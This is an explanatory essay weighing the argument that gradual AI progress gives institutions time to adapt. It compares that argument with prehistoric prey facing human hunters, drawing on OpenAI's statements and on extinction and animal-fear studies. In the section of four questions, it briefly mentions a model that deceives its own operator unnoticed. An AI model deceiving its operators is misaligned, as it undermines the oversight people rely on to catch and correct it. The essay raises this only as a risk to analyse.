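# Whether gradual AI progress gives human institutions time to adapt, as some prey adapted to human hunters

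## The claim that slow AI progress gives society time to adapt

According to a common argument, society can cope with very powerful AI as long as it becomes powerful gradually. Institutions such as governments, courts, schools and companies would meet each new danger while it was still small, learn from it, and build defences before a bigger one arrived. They would not get that practice if very capable systems appeared all at once.

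Some people support this claim by comparing AI to prehistoric human hunters and humanity to their prey. Between about 52,000 and 9,000 BCE, more than 178 species of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms died out, according to Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022). Australia and the Americas, where skilled human hunters arrived suddenly, lost most of their megafauna, or large land animals. African mammals that lived alongside human ancestors mostly survived. People who make the comparison hope that gradual AI progress will put humanity in the position of the African animals.

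Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Prey animals with long exposure to humans survived better than prey that met skilled human hunters suddenly.
2. The long exposure caused the better survival, because it let the animals adapt.
3. AI that improves gradually gives human institutions a similar exposure.
4. So human institutions can adapt to AI.

These lines need different kinds of support. Fossil counts can test whether prey with long exposure to human hunters survived better, but they can't show why on their own, because the continents also differed in climate and in the kinds of animals they held. The step from animals to institutions is an analogy, and its strength depends on how alike the two are in whatever mattered for survival. The conclusion is only that institutions *can* adapt, and a parliament with ten years' warning might still not use the time to prepare.

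### Who makes the argument

The hopeful reading of Africa's extinction record appears in a post by kpurens on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* is mostly about how humans quickly caused extinctions on every continent they settled, mainly among large mammals that competed with them. At the end, kpurens notes that few species vanished in Africa, where megafauna evolved alongside humans, and infers that "co-evolution can reduce extinction risks". People who evolve along with AI might likewise find ways to make it less dangerous. kpurens also cites dogs as a species that benefited from partnership with humans. The passage is a few sentences long, and kpurens does not discuss how fast AI improves. One commenter offered a more pessimistic precedent,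 that of perhaps a dozen human-like species that have lived over the last several million years, only one is left.

The idea that African animals survived because the threat grew slowly has an older source. "Up To The Starting Line", the first chapter of Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), says that most big mammals of Africa and Eurasia survived because they had lived beside early humans for hundreds of thousands or millions of years. Those humans began as poor hunters and improved slowly, so the animals had "ample time to evolve a fear of humans". The dodo of Mauritius and the moas of New Zealand, by contrast, met people who already hunted well. Diamond was explaining human history, not AI, but this is the part of the prehistoric story that looks most like gradual AI progress, with a threat that starts out weak and grows slowly enough for its targets to keep up.

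Our World in Data, which kpurens cites for Africa, suggests that long contact may have made the human impact on African mammals smaller as well as more gradual, with hunters and prey perhaps already in a kind of balance. This differs slightly from Diamond's account, in which the animals changed. The animals may simply have faced less pressure, which would be less encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from them.

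The claim that slow AI progress gives society time to adapt comes largely from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI preferred a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that gradual change would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and downsides themselves, adjust the economy and pass regulation. It would also allow "society and AI to co-evolve" while the stakes were fairly low.

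OpenAI continued to describe society and AI as co-evolving. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that the company releases products early and frequently partly to give society and AI "time to co-evolve". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that society already "finds ways" to co-evolve with AI. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) added that co-evolution "requires time". In August 2026, he told an interviewer that society and the model would evolve together. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) explained that he meant social choices should steer AI.

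OpenAI has also come to put more weight on slowing down. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate action between countries, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work can keep pace. They wanted the same for what they call societal resilience, meaning all the organisations and systems that help a society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI. The 2023 statement had already allowed that developers might need to slow down to give society time, but the later statements are more urgent. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that the window for setting up safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it is closing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed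 limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

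In the 2023 statement, gradual progress is mainly something to encourage by releasing systems early, but by late 2026 somebody may have to enforce it. The premise that AI will improve gradually is therefore partly a prediction and partly a policy, which could fail.

In making this case, OpenAI compares AI with other technologies, not with prey animals. Altman and Pachocki point to cars, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, licences and crash tests, and the 2025 recommendations mention building codes and computer security. OpenAI's case could still rest on the history of cars if the prey comparison were a bad one. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Craig Mundie came a little closer to biology in an essay for Time shortly after the 2024 US election. They wrote that humanity has coevolved with other species for eons and must now do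 so with AI, but they didn't mention prey or extinct mammals either.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI releases successively stronger AI systems to the public so that the company and society can learn from each before the next, a practice it calls iterative deployment. The fullest account is in OpenAI's 2025 web page *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment, for which it could only rehearse. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In its view, real use reveals threats that laboratory tests miss, those findings guide the next round of safety measures, and the public gets used to the technology.

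In this scheme, both the developer and society learn, but the prey comparison covers only society. No one in prehistory studied the effects of hunting and then redesigned the hunters to be safer, as a developer can with an AI system.

Critics have disputed OpenAI's account of how it came to favour gradual release. In 2019 the company at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI's 2025 page attributes that decision to its earlier view that AI progress would be discontinuous. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, replied that GPT-2's step-by-step release was already iterative, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He also complained, according to Fortune (2025), that the page pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate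 danger. Altman later gave an account closer to Brundage's in *Our principles*, where he called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but said it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. The dispute also concerns what "gradual release" means, since releasing a system early so that people get used to it is nearly the opposite of holding it back until they are ready.

### How prey come to cope with a hunter

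"Adapting" covers several processes, and they run at very different speeds.

Natural selection takes generations. Animals whose traits help them survive leave more offspring, which inherit some of those traits. If nervous deer escape hunters more often than calm deer, and nervousness runs in families, the herd becomes more nervous over time, though no individual deer has changed. Many calm deer die in the process. Large mammals also breed slowly, so hunters may wipe out a herd before it has adapted.

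Learning is a change in behaviour within one animal's life. A deer that escapes a hunter may keep its distance from then on. In social learning, animals learn from others, so a calf that runs when its mother runs does not need a narrow escape of its own. Behaviour learned this way can spread through a herd within a generation. Social learning is probably the closest parallel in nature to what institutions do when one hospital circulates a warning and the others act on it.

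Filtering can look like adaptation. Suppose a region has ten large species, and early, clumsy hunters wipe out the four easiest to kill. Much later, better hunters arrive and wipe out one more. Someone who counts only the later losses finds that five species out of six survived, and might conclude that long exposure had helped them adapt. But the survivors were hardy from the start, and the vulnerable species were already gone. Filtering would therefore make long-exposed prey more likely to survive even if exposure hadn't let them adapt. Similarly, badly defended companies can fail and leave the rest looking robust, but a country has only one legislature, so if it fails, no others remain.

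Naivety is a prey animal's failure to recognise a predator, or to respond to it effectively, because it lacks experience with that predator. An animal may ignore an approaching human, or it may see the danger but respond badly. For example, standing its ground could work well against wolves but badly against people with spears. An institution can also fail in the second way if it knows that AI-written fraud exists but still checks for spelling mistakes to detect it.

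Coevolution, in the strict sense, is change in two populations in which each alters the selection acting on the other. For example, cheetahs catch the slower antelopes, and as antelopes get faster, the slower cheetahs go hungry. Diamond says that African mammals coevolved with early humans, but he describes only how the animals grew fearful as hunters improved. He does not show that fearful prey then made hunters better. OpenAI uses "co-evolve" even more loosely, to mean roughly that society and AI adjust to each other. In this looser sense, society does have one real advantage over prey animals, which had no influence on how hunters designed their weapons. Laws, customers and public anger can change what the next AI system is like.

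### Three meanings of "gradual"

People who agree that AI progress will be gradual may be agreeing about different things.

People who call AI progress gradual may mean that capability increases in small steps, with each system only somewhat better than the one before, which is how OpenAI's account of iterative deployment uses "continuous". Or they may mean that progress is slow, with years between one level of capability and the next. Small steps don't guarantee a slow pace, because they can come in quick succession.

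AI progress can be smooth without being slow. Altman writes in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In base ten, every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If resources grow tenfold a year, AI gains one unit a year; if they grow tenfold a month, it gains one a month. A graph of intelligence against resources is equally smooth in both cases. But while a legislature spends two years passing a law, AI gains two units in the first case and twenty-four in the second.

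The growth rates in that example are invented, but published work on AI safety raises the same worry. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of a technical report on AGI safety, sets out the report's assumption that capabilities will not jump as long as computing power and research effort rise steadily. It also warns that AI could speed up AI research so much that developers have very little calendar time to notice problems and react. OpenAI's 2023 statement similarly describes a transition that may start slowly and then go quickly in its final stages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, asked in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* what "continuous" was supposed to mean, and called OpenAI's messaging about pace confusing.

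Finally, slow progress can mean slow adoption, where a capability exists for years before most people rely on it. OpenAI's 2025 recommendations call the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense", and note how little daily life changed once computers could hold a human-like conversation. Slow adoption limits the damage from mistakes, but it also limits practice, since a court that has never seen AI-faked evidence has had no practice in handling it. Adoption also may not be slow for everyone, and fraudsters may start using a new tool well before courts do.

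The same OpenAI document describes two schools of thought on this question. One sees AI as a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, that people can adjust to and ordinary policy can cope with. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread at unprecedented speed, in which case typical regulation may not be able to do much.

### Four questions to put to each case

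Whether animals had time to adapt depends on the number of years and also on the answers to four questions. These questions apply equally to animals such as moose and to human institutions such as election offices.

1. **Did early encounters leave survivors who could learn?** Learning needs an animal that got away, and natural selection needs enough survivors to breed. OpenAI's wish to avoid situations with only one chance to get things right is a wish for a good answer here.

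2. **Was the danger recognisable?** Prey can only become wary of something they can connect with harm. If the harm comes long after the encounter, or looks like something harmless, exposure teaches little. Among the risks OpenAI lists is a model that deceives its own operator, and a danger of that kind could go unnoticed through many encounters.

3. **How fast did defences improve compared with the threat?** What counts is the relative speed. Slow learners can survive a hunter who improves more slowly still, and quick learners can lose to one who improves faster. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023 when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise.

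4. **Did the threat then change in kind?** A defence that fits the old threat may be useless against a new one. Diamond's chapter contains a possible example. The southern African hunters of 100,000 years ago mostly took animals that were easy to kill, whereas later people had spear-throwers and eventually bows, which kill from a distance. An animal that had learned exactly how close it could safely let a human come would have had to learn it again. OpenAI allows for something similar with AI: lessons from earlier models, its safety page says, are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

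## African mammals that lived alongside human ancestors

Africa offers the best support for the idea that prey can keep up with a hunter who improves slowly. Its large mammals lived for millions of years beside hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line), and most survived when humans became skilled hunters. It is harder to show that they survived because they had adapted.

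### Losses and the length of contact

*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) tests whether contact with hominins predicts survival. It lists every mammal species of 10 kilograms or more known to have disappeared worldwide, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, counting only species found at a directly dated site. The list contains 177 species and stops at 1,000 years ago because the human role in later extinctions is much clearer.

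They then divided the land into 229 regions, each roughly the size of a country or an American state, and calculated the share of large mammal species each had lost. A share is fairer than a count because some regions had more species to lose. Texas lost the most species (33), but Uruguay lost the largest share (78%).

Finally, they sorted the regions by how long their animals had lived alongside hominins. Sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins originated, had the longest contact. In most of Europe and Asia, animals had met archaic humans such as *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals before *Homo sapiens* arrived. In Australia and the Americas, *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin the animals met.

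No region of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammal species. Of the regions where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, only three lost less than 30%, and all three are doubtful cases. Two are small coastal states in North America, where the fossil record is probably incomplete. The third is Japan, but many of its species had ranges that brought them into contact with archaic humans. Losses in Europe and Asia fell in between and varied widely.

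Contact history alone, meaning which of the three groups a region belonged to, explained 64% of the variation in how much regions lost. The best model based only on climate explained 20%. It used the change in temperature since the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and the speed at which rainfall zones had moved across the land. South America's climate changed about as much as sub-Saharan Africa's did, yet South America's losses were among the worst in the world.

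Neighbouring regions tend to resemble each other, so the 229 regions aren't independent tests. Sandom and colleagues reran the analysis with a model that allows for this, and contact history still mattered. They also repeated it with a threshold of 44 kilograms instead of 10 and got a similar result.

Statistical corrections cannot get around the fact that hominins originated only once, though. Every region in the longest-contact group is in sub-Saharan Africa, so something else peculiar to that part of the world could explain its low losses. Archaic humans settled southern Asia early and densely, and its losses were low too. This helps a little, but two places with long contact and mild extinctions are still not many.

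There is good evidence that mammals with long exposure to hominins survived better. Sandom and colleagues mention three possible reasons, but their analysis does not distinguish between them. The animals may have coevolved with hominins, earlier hominins may already have killed off the vulnerable species, or disease may have kept human numbers down in Africa. Only coevolution would encourage someone who hopes institutions will adapt to AI.

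### What adaptation would have looked like

In their review *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) argue strongly that humans caused the extinctions, but they concede that if African mammals did adapt to human ancestors, it is "unclear what form such adaptation would take".

Some animals that people hunt today have become smaller or started to reproduce faster. Both changes may be adaptations to hunting. If hunters prefer big animals, small ones leave more offspring, and an animal that breeds young is more likely to breed before someone kills it.

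But surviving species also shrank over the same period on continents that lost most of their megafauna, so shrinking evidently didn't prevent those losses and can't be what set Africa apart. The review's examples include American bison, jaguars, coyotes, European brown bears and kangaroos. Late Pleistocene bison, from the end of the last ice age or before, were on average 37% larger than today's.

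Surviving species did not necessarily cope well either, since a species that fell from a million animals to ten thousand still counts as a survivor. Svenning and colleagues describe a study of the genomes of 139 living species of large mammals from every continent except Antarctica. Researchers can use the variation within a single animal's genome to estimate roughly how large its ancestors' breeding population was at different times. More than 90% of the species had declined steeply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and none had grown significantly. Larger species had declined more severely.

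### Were the easy targets already gone?

Africa's low losses could instead be the result of filtering, if the most vulnerable species had already died out. The count by Sandom and colleagues excludes any species that died out 500,000 years ago, both from the losses and from the species at risk.

Africa lost many large animals early. According to Svenning and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa's sabre-toothed cats had all gone by the Early Pleistocene, which began about 2.6 million years ago and ended nearly 800,000 years ago. Other early losses may include *Deinotherium* (a relative of elephants), *Sivatherium* (a heavily built giraffe) and a giant relative of today's gelada monkey. Researchers have found signs that hominins butchered these three plant-eaters. That doesn't prove that hominins wiped them out, since hominins could have cut up animals that had died of other causes, or killed a few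 from a species that was already in decline.

Tortoises provide a clearer comparison, because a giant tortoise has few ways of becoming harder to catch. The largest ones disappeared first in Africa, then in mainland Eurasia, then in Australia and the Americas, and last on islands, which is roughly the order in which hominins reached those places. Africa's giant tortoises had the same slow introduction to hominins that is supposed to have helped African mammals, but they still died out.

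The main objection to this version of filtering is that Africa's decline may have begun too early for hominins to have caused it. In *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026) used 3,327 fossil records to study 396 species of African ungulates (hoofed mammals, plus elephants and their relatives) over the last 23 million years. They trained a neural network to estimate how often new species formed and existing ones died out, depending on body size, teeth, family and the dryness of the climate.

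A group of species can dwindle without an unusual number of extinctions if it produces too few new species to replace those it loses. Cantalapiedra and colleagues found that this happened to megaherbivores, plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more. When Africa was at its driest, species under 45 kilograms died out at a rate about 15% higher than megaherbivores, but they also produced new species 2.2 times as fast. Drying sped up the formation of new species among smaller animals and slowed it among some of the largest. Meanwhile, extinction rates roughly tripled for ungulates in general.

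Local diversity among the megaherbivores began to fall as early as 4 million years ago, well before hominins could hunt such animals or do much to change their surroundings. Lauer, Lawing and colleagues (2023), in *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene*, found a similar pattern in eastern Africa, where the variety of body sizes and tooth types among herbivores of 44 kilograms or more began to decline about 5 million years ago. The number of species began a long-term decline about 3.25 million years ago, slightly before the date they give for the first simple stone tools. Grassland was spreading at the time. The cause of a later loss, of whole branches of the family tree, is harder to identify because it became noticeable between 1.9 and 1.7 million years ago, when the climate was becoming more variable and *Homo erectus* was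 appearing with better tools.

Svenning and colleagues take a possible early human role more seriously. They cite work suggesting that hominins affected other animals from 2 to 4 million years ago as they began competing with large carnivores for meat. The timing makes a hominin role more plausible in the decline of sabre-toothed cats, which may have lost food to hominins, than in the first declines among the giant herbivores. The model used by Cantalapiedra and colleagues has wide margins of error, and its fossils come mostly from savannas, wetlands and woodland, so we can learn little from it about tropical forests. Cantalapiedra and colleagues also allow that human hunting may have contributed to some extinctions. Still, their evidence makes it hard to blame hominins for all of Africa's early decline.

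If drying caused most of the early extinctions, the remaining species survived for reasons that had little to do with hunters. High-crowned teeth, for example, helped because they last longer on a diet of gritty grass. The early extinctions might still have indirectly reduced later losses to hunters. Elsewhere, the largest species were the most likely to die out after skilled hunters arrived, so a continent that already had fewer giant species would have had fewer to lose.

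Filtering of either kind probably accounts for part of Africa's low losses, but it doesn't explain how elephants and skilled hunters shared the continent for so long. Svenning and colleagues count 57 species of megaherbivore worldwide, of which only 11 survived to 1,000 CE. About half of those 11 live in Africa, including elephants, rhinos, hippos and giraffes. These animals are huge, breed slowly and carry a great deal of meat, so if earlier hominins had removed everything that was easy or rewarding to kill, it's odd that they left these.

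### Perhaps the hunters were fewer

One answer is that people hunted African animals less. Sandom and colleagues and Svenning and colleagues both mention that parasites and germs that had evolved with hominins in Africa and southern Asia may have made people there sicker and kept their numbers down. People who settled a new continent might have left some of those diseases behind. If this explanation is right, African prey benefited from the coevolution of hominins and their parasites without having to change. Svenning and colleagues also mention that some animals may have survived in places that were hard for people to reach.

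These suggestions are reasonable, but neither study measures how many hunters there were per elephant in prehistoric Africa. If disease was the main reason, long exposure by itself would have done little, and the lesson for AI would be about having an independent limit on the threat.

Some evidence suggests that hunting in Africa changed over time. Barkai (2026) analysed 71 collections of animal bones that people left at sites in South Africa and Lesotho over a quarter of a million years. Because most of the region's large mammals survived, researchers can follow hunting there over a much longer period than in places where the animals vanished quickly.

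Barkai estimated how much of the meat and other tissue from hunted animals came from each size class. Animals over 1,000 kilograms supplied about half in the earlier period and only 8% in the later one. The average prey animal's weight also fell with each tenfold decrease in years before the present, by 55% based on the minimum number of individual animals or by 41% based on identified bones. By the first measure, the average prey animal would have weighed a little under half as much 25,000 years ago as it did 250,000 years ago, and about a fifth as much by 2,500 years ago.

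This could mean that people had made the largest animals scarce even though few of those species died out, but Barkai does not draw that conclusion. Most of the earlier bones come from the coast and most of the later ones from inland, so part of the change could reflect where archaeologists have dug. Changes in sea level explain a late burst of large prey at the Cape coast, but not the broader decline. Hunters may also have sought fat, because people can get only a limited share of their energy from protein. Prey that was probably rich in fat supplied more than half of the total throughout, and its share fell less than that of large prey in general. Barkai treats depletion by humans and a preference for fat as compatible explanations, and proposes testing them with the ages of the killed animals and genetic records of past population sizes.

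A falling share of large prey among the bones in human rubbish heaps would also fit with successful adaptation. If elephants had learned to keep well away from people, hunters would have brought home fewer of them, and the heaps would look much as they would if elephants had become rare. To tell which happened, one has to look at how living animals behave.

### Fear of human voices

African mammals today are afraid of people. For *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023) put automatic cameras with loudspeakers at 21 waterholes in and around Kruger National Park, which has one of the world's largest lion populations. When an animal triggered a camera, a speaker about 10 metres away played the sound of people talking calmly in local languages, lions growling, dogs barking, gunshots or, for comparison, harmless birds. All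 the sounds were equally loud.

Over 4,238 trials, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the waterhole in 40% less time. The trials covered 19 kinds of animal, counting a pooled group of smaller carnivores as one. In 18 of the 19, the animals either ran more often or left faster when they heard people. Giraffes, zebras, leopards and hyenas ran significantly more often from people, while rhinos and elephants abandoned the water significantly faster, which is a real sacrifice in the dry season.

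Elephants responded differently to lions and humans. When they heard lions, they sometimes bunched together and advanced, and a few attacked the loudspeaker. They never did this when they heard people. Adult elephants can usually drive lions away, but charging at armed humans is likely to get them killed. Unlike naive prey, the elephants recognised the danger and responded in a way that suited it.

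Animals elsewhere react in much the same way, so the millions of years that African animals spent with hominins may not fully explain their reaction. *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* (McGann, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment on a sheep farm in Tasmania. Taken together, kangaroos, wallabies, pademelons and possums fled from human voices in 44% of trials and from dogs, the next most frightening sound, in 19%. The ratio was 2.4, compared with 2.0 for people and lions in South Africa.

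People have hunted Australian marsupials for only about 50,000 years, and no earlier hominin hunted them. Similar experiments have found a strong fear of humans in Asia, Europe and North America too. Living animals outside Africa descend from the survivors, so this doesn't show that the extinct species were equally wary when people arrived. But it means that a strong fear of humans can develop without Africa's unusually long history with hominins. So the fear seen in Kruger today is weak evidence that this history saved African mammals.

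Both experiments also took place where people still kill animals. Poachers hunt in the Kruger area despite its protection, and some hunting there is legal. In Tasmania, people kill at least a million marsupials a year. The animals' fear could come from recent hunting, ancient hunting or both.

### Inherited or learned?

The best evidence that at least some of this wariness is learned comes from elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park. Maasai herders there sometimes clash with elephants over water and grazing, and Maasai men occasionally spear them. Kamba men, who mostly farm, rarely threaten elephants inside the park. For *Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues* (2014), McComb, Shannon and colleagues recorded people from both groups saying, in their own languages, that a group of elephants was coming. They then played the recordings to nearly fifty elephant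 families from a hidden speaker 50 metres away.

Elephant families were more likely to bunch up defensively and sniff the air when they heard Maasai men than when they heard Kamba men. They also reacted more strongly to Maasai men than to Maasai women or boys, who do not spear elephants. The researchers altered some recordings to give men's voices the pitch and resonance of women's, and vice versa. The elephants still reacted more to the recordings of men, so they must have used other cues, perhaps the rhythm or breathiness of speech.

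The elephants also made audible calls in only 10% of cases after hearing people, compared with 67% after hearing lions in earlier work. They retreated from the voices of Maasai men 57% of the time, while elephants in another experiment always retreated from the men's scent. McComb and colleagues suggest that men who are talking may be less likely to be hunting than men who are silent, so it can make sense for elephants to wait and find out more.

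Elephants are very unlikely to inherit a fear of the Maasai language. Languages change far faster than an animal with such long generations could evolve to recognise them, and recognising Maasai would be useless to elephants in most of Africa. McComb and colleagues conclude that elephants must learn the distinction as they grow up, probably from each other, and that young ones can also follow the oldest female. According to a later review, *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions*, animals probably learn which kinds of people are dangerous by associating some feature of those people with a bad experience.

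An elephant need not have had that experience itself. McComb told National Geographic for *Elephants Hear Age, Gender, Ethnicity in Human Voices* that spearing at Amboseli had fallen considerably by the time of the experiment, but Maasai voices still made the elephants wary. The magazine interpreted this to mean that once some members of a family have had a bad encounter, the others pick up the fear and the family keeps it. Elephants can also spread fear through alarm calls. In *African Elephant Alarm Calls Distinguish between Threats from Humans and Bees*, researchers played the voices of Samburu tribesmen to 14 elephant families in Kenya. National Geographic reports that elephants give different alarm calls for humans and for bees. Other elephants become watchful and run when they hear either call, but only the bee call makes them shake their heads, presumably to get rid of bees.

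If elephants depend on their elders in this way, removing the elders should do lasting damage. *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* indirectly supports this. It compared Amboseli elephants with those in Pilanesberg, a South African population whose social structure had been disrupted by culling. Amboseli elephants became more defensive when they heard the calls of older, more dominant elephants, but Pilanesberg elephants did not distinguish between callers by age. The study tested how elephants judge other elephants, not people, but it suggests that a herd can lose knowledge its members would normally pass on.

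These findings don't rule out the possibility that fear of people is partly inherited. African mammals might be born with a general nervousness about upright, talking animals and learn the details later. Or long exposure to people might have favoured individuals that learned about them quickly. Testing this would require animals that had never met a person and had no experienced relatives to copy, but the experiments in Kruger, Tasmania and Amboseli all used wild animals living near people.

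Whether prey inherit or learn their fear of humans matters for the comparison with AI. If the fear is mostly inherited, it took many generations to evolve, and prey needed the slow improvement in hominin hunting that Jared Diamond described. If it's mostly learned, an elephant family can acquire it in years, and a million years of practice may have been unnecessary. The family would instead need a member who survived an encounter, a way to tell dangerous people from harmless ones, and elders who live long enough to pass the lesson on. There is good evidence that elephants learn this fear, but the fossil and genetic data behind the extinction studies contain no comparably good evidence that wariness is inherited.

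### Firearms

Humans have been able to kill adult African elephants since at least the end of the Pleistocene, as Zanette and colleagues point out, and hunters have used dogs against them for thousands of years. Guns later made the killing much faster, and the elephants' long experience of humans did not protect them.

The southern white rhino was once common in southern Africa, but by the usual estimates fewer than 100 were left around 1900, after a century of hunting with firearms. Widely used estimates put the number of elephants in Africa at about 1.3 million in 1979 and about 600,000 in 1989, after poachers had killed them for ivory, often with automatic rifles. The elephant population more than halved in less time than a female usually takes to grow up and have her first calf. Natural selection couldn't adapt the animals that quickly, and they evidently didn't learn quickly enough either.

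McComb similarly told National Geographic that elephants are very good at living beside people by avoiding dangerous situations, but that after a huge increase in poaching or the arrival of automatic weapons, "they can't adapt fast enough". One reason, according to her paper with Shannon, is that rapid change easily overwhelms animals with long generations and slow population growth, however clever they are.

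Rifles probably made things worse. A distance that is safe from a spear may be well within rifle range, and a herd that bunches together for protection makes a larger target. In the Kruger experiment, animals reacted to gunshots, but less than to calm human speech. Zanette and colleagues take this difference to mean that wildlife recognises people themselves as the real danger. But a fear that depends on hearing people talk is little help against a silent poacher a few hundred metres away.

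Ivory poaching may also have reduced the elephants' ability to learn. Older elephants tend to have bigger tusks, which gives poachers a reason to shoot them first, and they also have the most experience to pass on. The Pilanesberg results suggest that losing them could affect a herd for decades.

The southern white rhino recovered to around 20,000 animals by 2010 because people set aside reserves, restricted hunting and moved rhinos to new areas. There is no sign that the rhinos had learned to cope with rifles. Rhinos in the Kruger area hurry away from the sound of human voices, but poaching there has risen exponentially since 2008.

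## American and Australian mammals that met skilled hunters all at once

The Americas and Australia, where hominins arrived late and were already skilled hunters, lost most of their large mammals. That is what we would expect if Africa's large mammals survived because long contact with hominins gave them time to adapt. But researchers still disagree about how much of the loss people caused, and it is even less clear how much the animals' inexperience mattered.

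### When the animals disappeared

Most of the extinctions in Australia and New Guinea happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, according to Svenning and colleagues. Those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Some American species survived in some places until 7,000 to 5,000 years ago, well into the Holocene, the warm period after the last ice age.

Australia lost nearly 90% of its land species heavier than 44 kilograms, as Buckley, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) note in *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*. The lost species included giant kangaroos and *Thylacoleo*, a meat-eating marsupial that weighed more than 100 kilograms. North America lost at least 37 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals weighing 44 kilograms or more. That was about 80% of its genera of that size, according to *Climate change, not human population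 growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021).

We can be more confident that skilled hunters arrived suddenly than that the animals vanished suddenly. People may have reached Australia as early as 65,000 years ago, but Buckley and colleagues put the peak of extinctions on the mainland between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, and somewhat later in Tasmania. If the early arrival date is right, many Australian animals lived beside people for 15,000 years or more. For some species, though, the extinction date depends on a handful of reliably identified fossils.

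### Martin's overkill hypothesis

Until the 1960s, most researchers blamed the American extinctions on the warming at the end of the last ice age. Paul Martin, a geoscientist, doubted this because the animals had survived earlier warm periods. Radiocarbon dating had shown that people lived in North America while the animals were still alive, and Martin proposed that these people had hunted them to extinction. By the 1980s he was applying this idea, called the overkill hypothesis, to the whole world.

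In *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research*, Nagaoka, Rick and Wolverton (2018) examine each assumption behind Martin's overkill hypothesis. Martin drew on evidence from islands, where people had wiped out animals that evolved with few predators. But American mammals lived among sabre-toothed cats, dire wolves and bears, and must have had defences. Martin therefore supposed that humans hunted so efficiently, and so differently from other predators, that those defences didn't work. In his account, the animals were naive about humans in particular and died out before they could develop a suitable response.

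Naivety matters most in the fastest version of the hypothesis, known as blitzkrieg, in which hunters spread across a continent and kill off its large animals within a few centuries. A small number of hunters could hardly do this so quickly unless the animals were easy to kill. Slower versions, which can hold even if the prey were warier, spread the hunting over thousands of years. One of these, nicknamed sitzkrieg, adds fire, fragmented habitat and disease.

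Nagaoka and colleagues object that nobody has demonstrated that the animals failed to respond to human hunters, or how efficient the hunters were, although other researchers often treat both as facts. The objection is fair, because a bone may show that a spear hit an animal but not whether the animal had tried to run. The case for naivety in America and Australia is therefore indirect. It depends partly on whether the extinctions would be hard to explain without naivety, which simulations can help test.

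### A simulated extinction

Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, models a group of people who arrive on a new continent and hunt a single prey species. The model has two equations, which a computer applies once for every year. The first gives the number of people:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + rₕHₜ(1 − Hₜ/Kₕ)

Hₜ is the number of people in year t, rₕ is their maximum growth rate, and Kₕ is the largest number of people the land can support. When there are few people, the expression in brackets is close to 1 and the population grows at nearly its maximum rate. As the population approaches Kₕ, the expression falls towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

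The second equation gives the number of prey:

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + rₐAₜ(1 − Aₜ/Kₐ) − hHₜ

The prey population grows in the same way, but hunters kill hHₜ animals each year, where h is the number each person kills per year.

Surovell starts with 100 people, whose numbers grow by at most 1% a year towards a limit of 10,000. The land holds 100,000 prey, which can increase by at most 14% a year. That is the expected rate for a plant-eater of about 700 kilograms, roughly the size of an extinct North American camel. Each person kills 0.75 animals a year.

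The prey die out after 514 years. If the human population grows by up to 3.5% a year instead, they die out after 170.

Surovell also ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of settings, and the prey died out in 99.1% of them. The exceptions mostly combined few people and light hunting with abundant, fast-breeding prey. Surovell assumed overkill to find out what traces it would leave in the ground, so these results aren't evidence that it happened.

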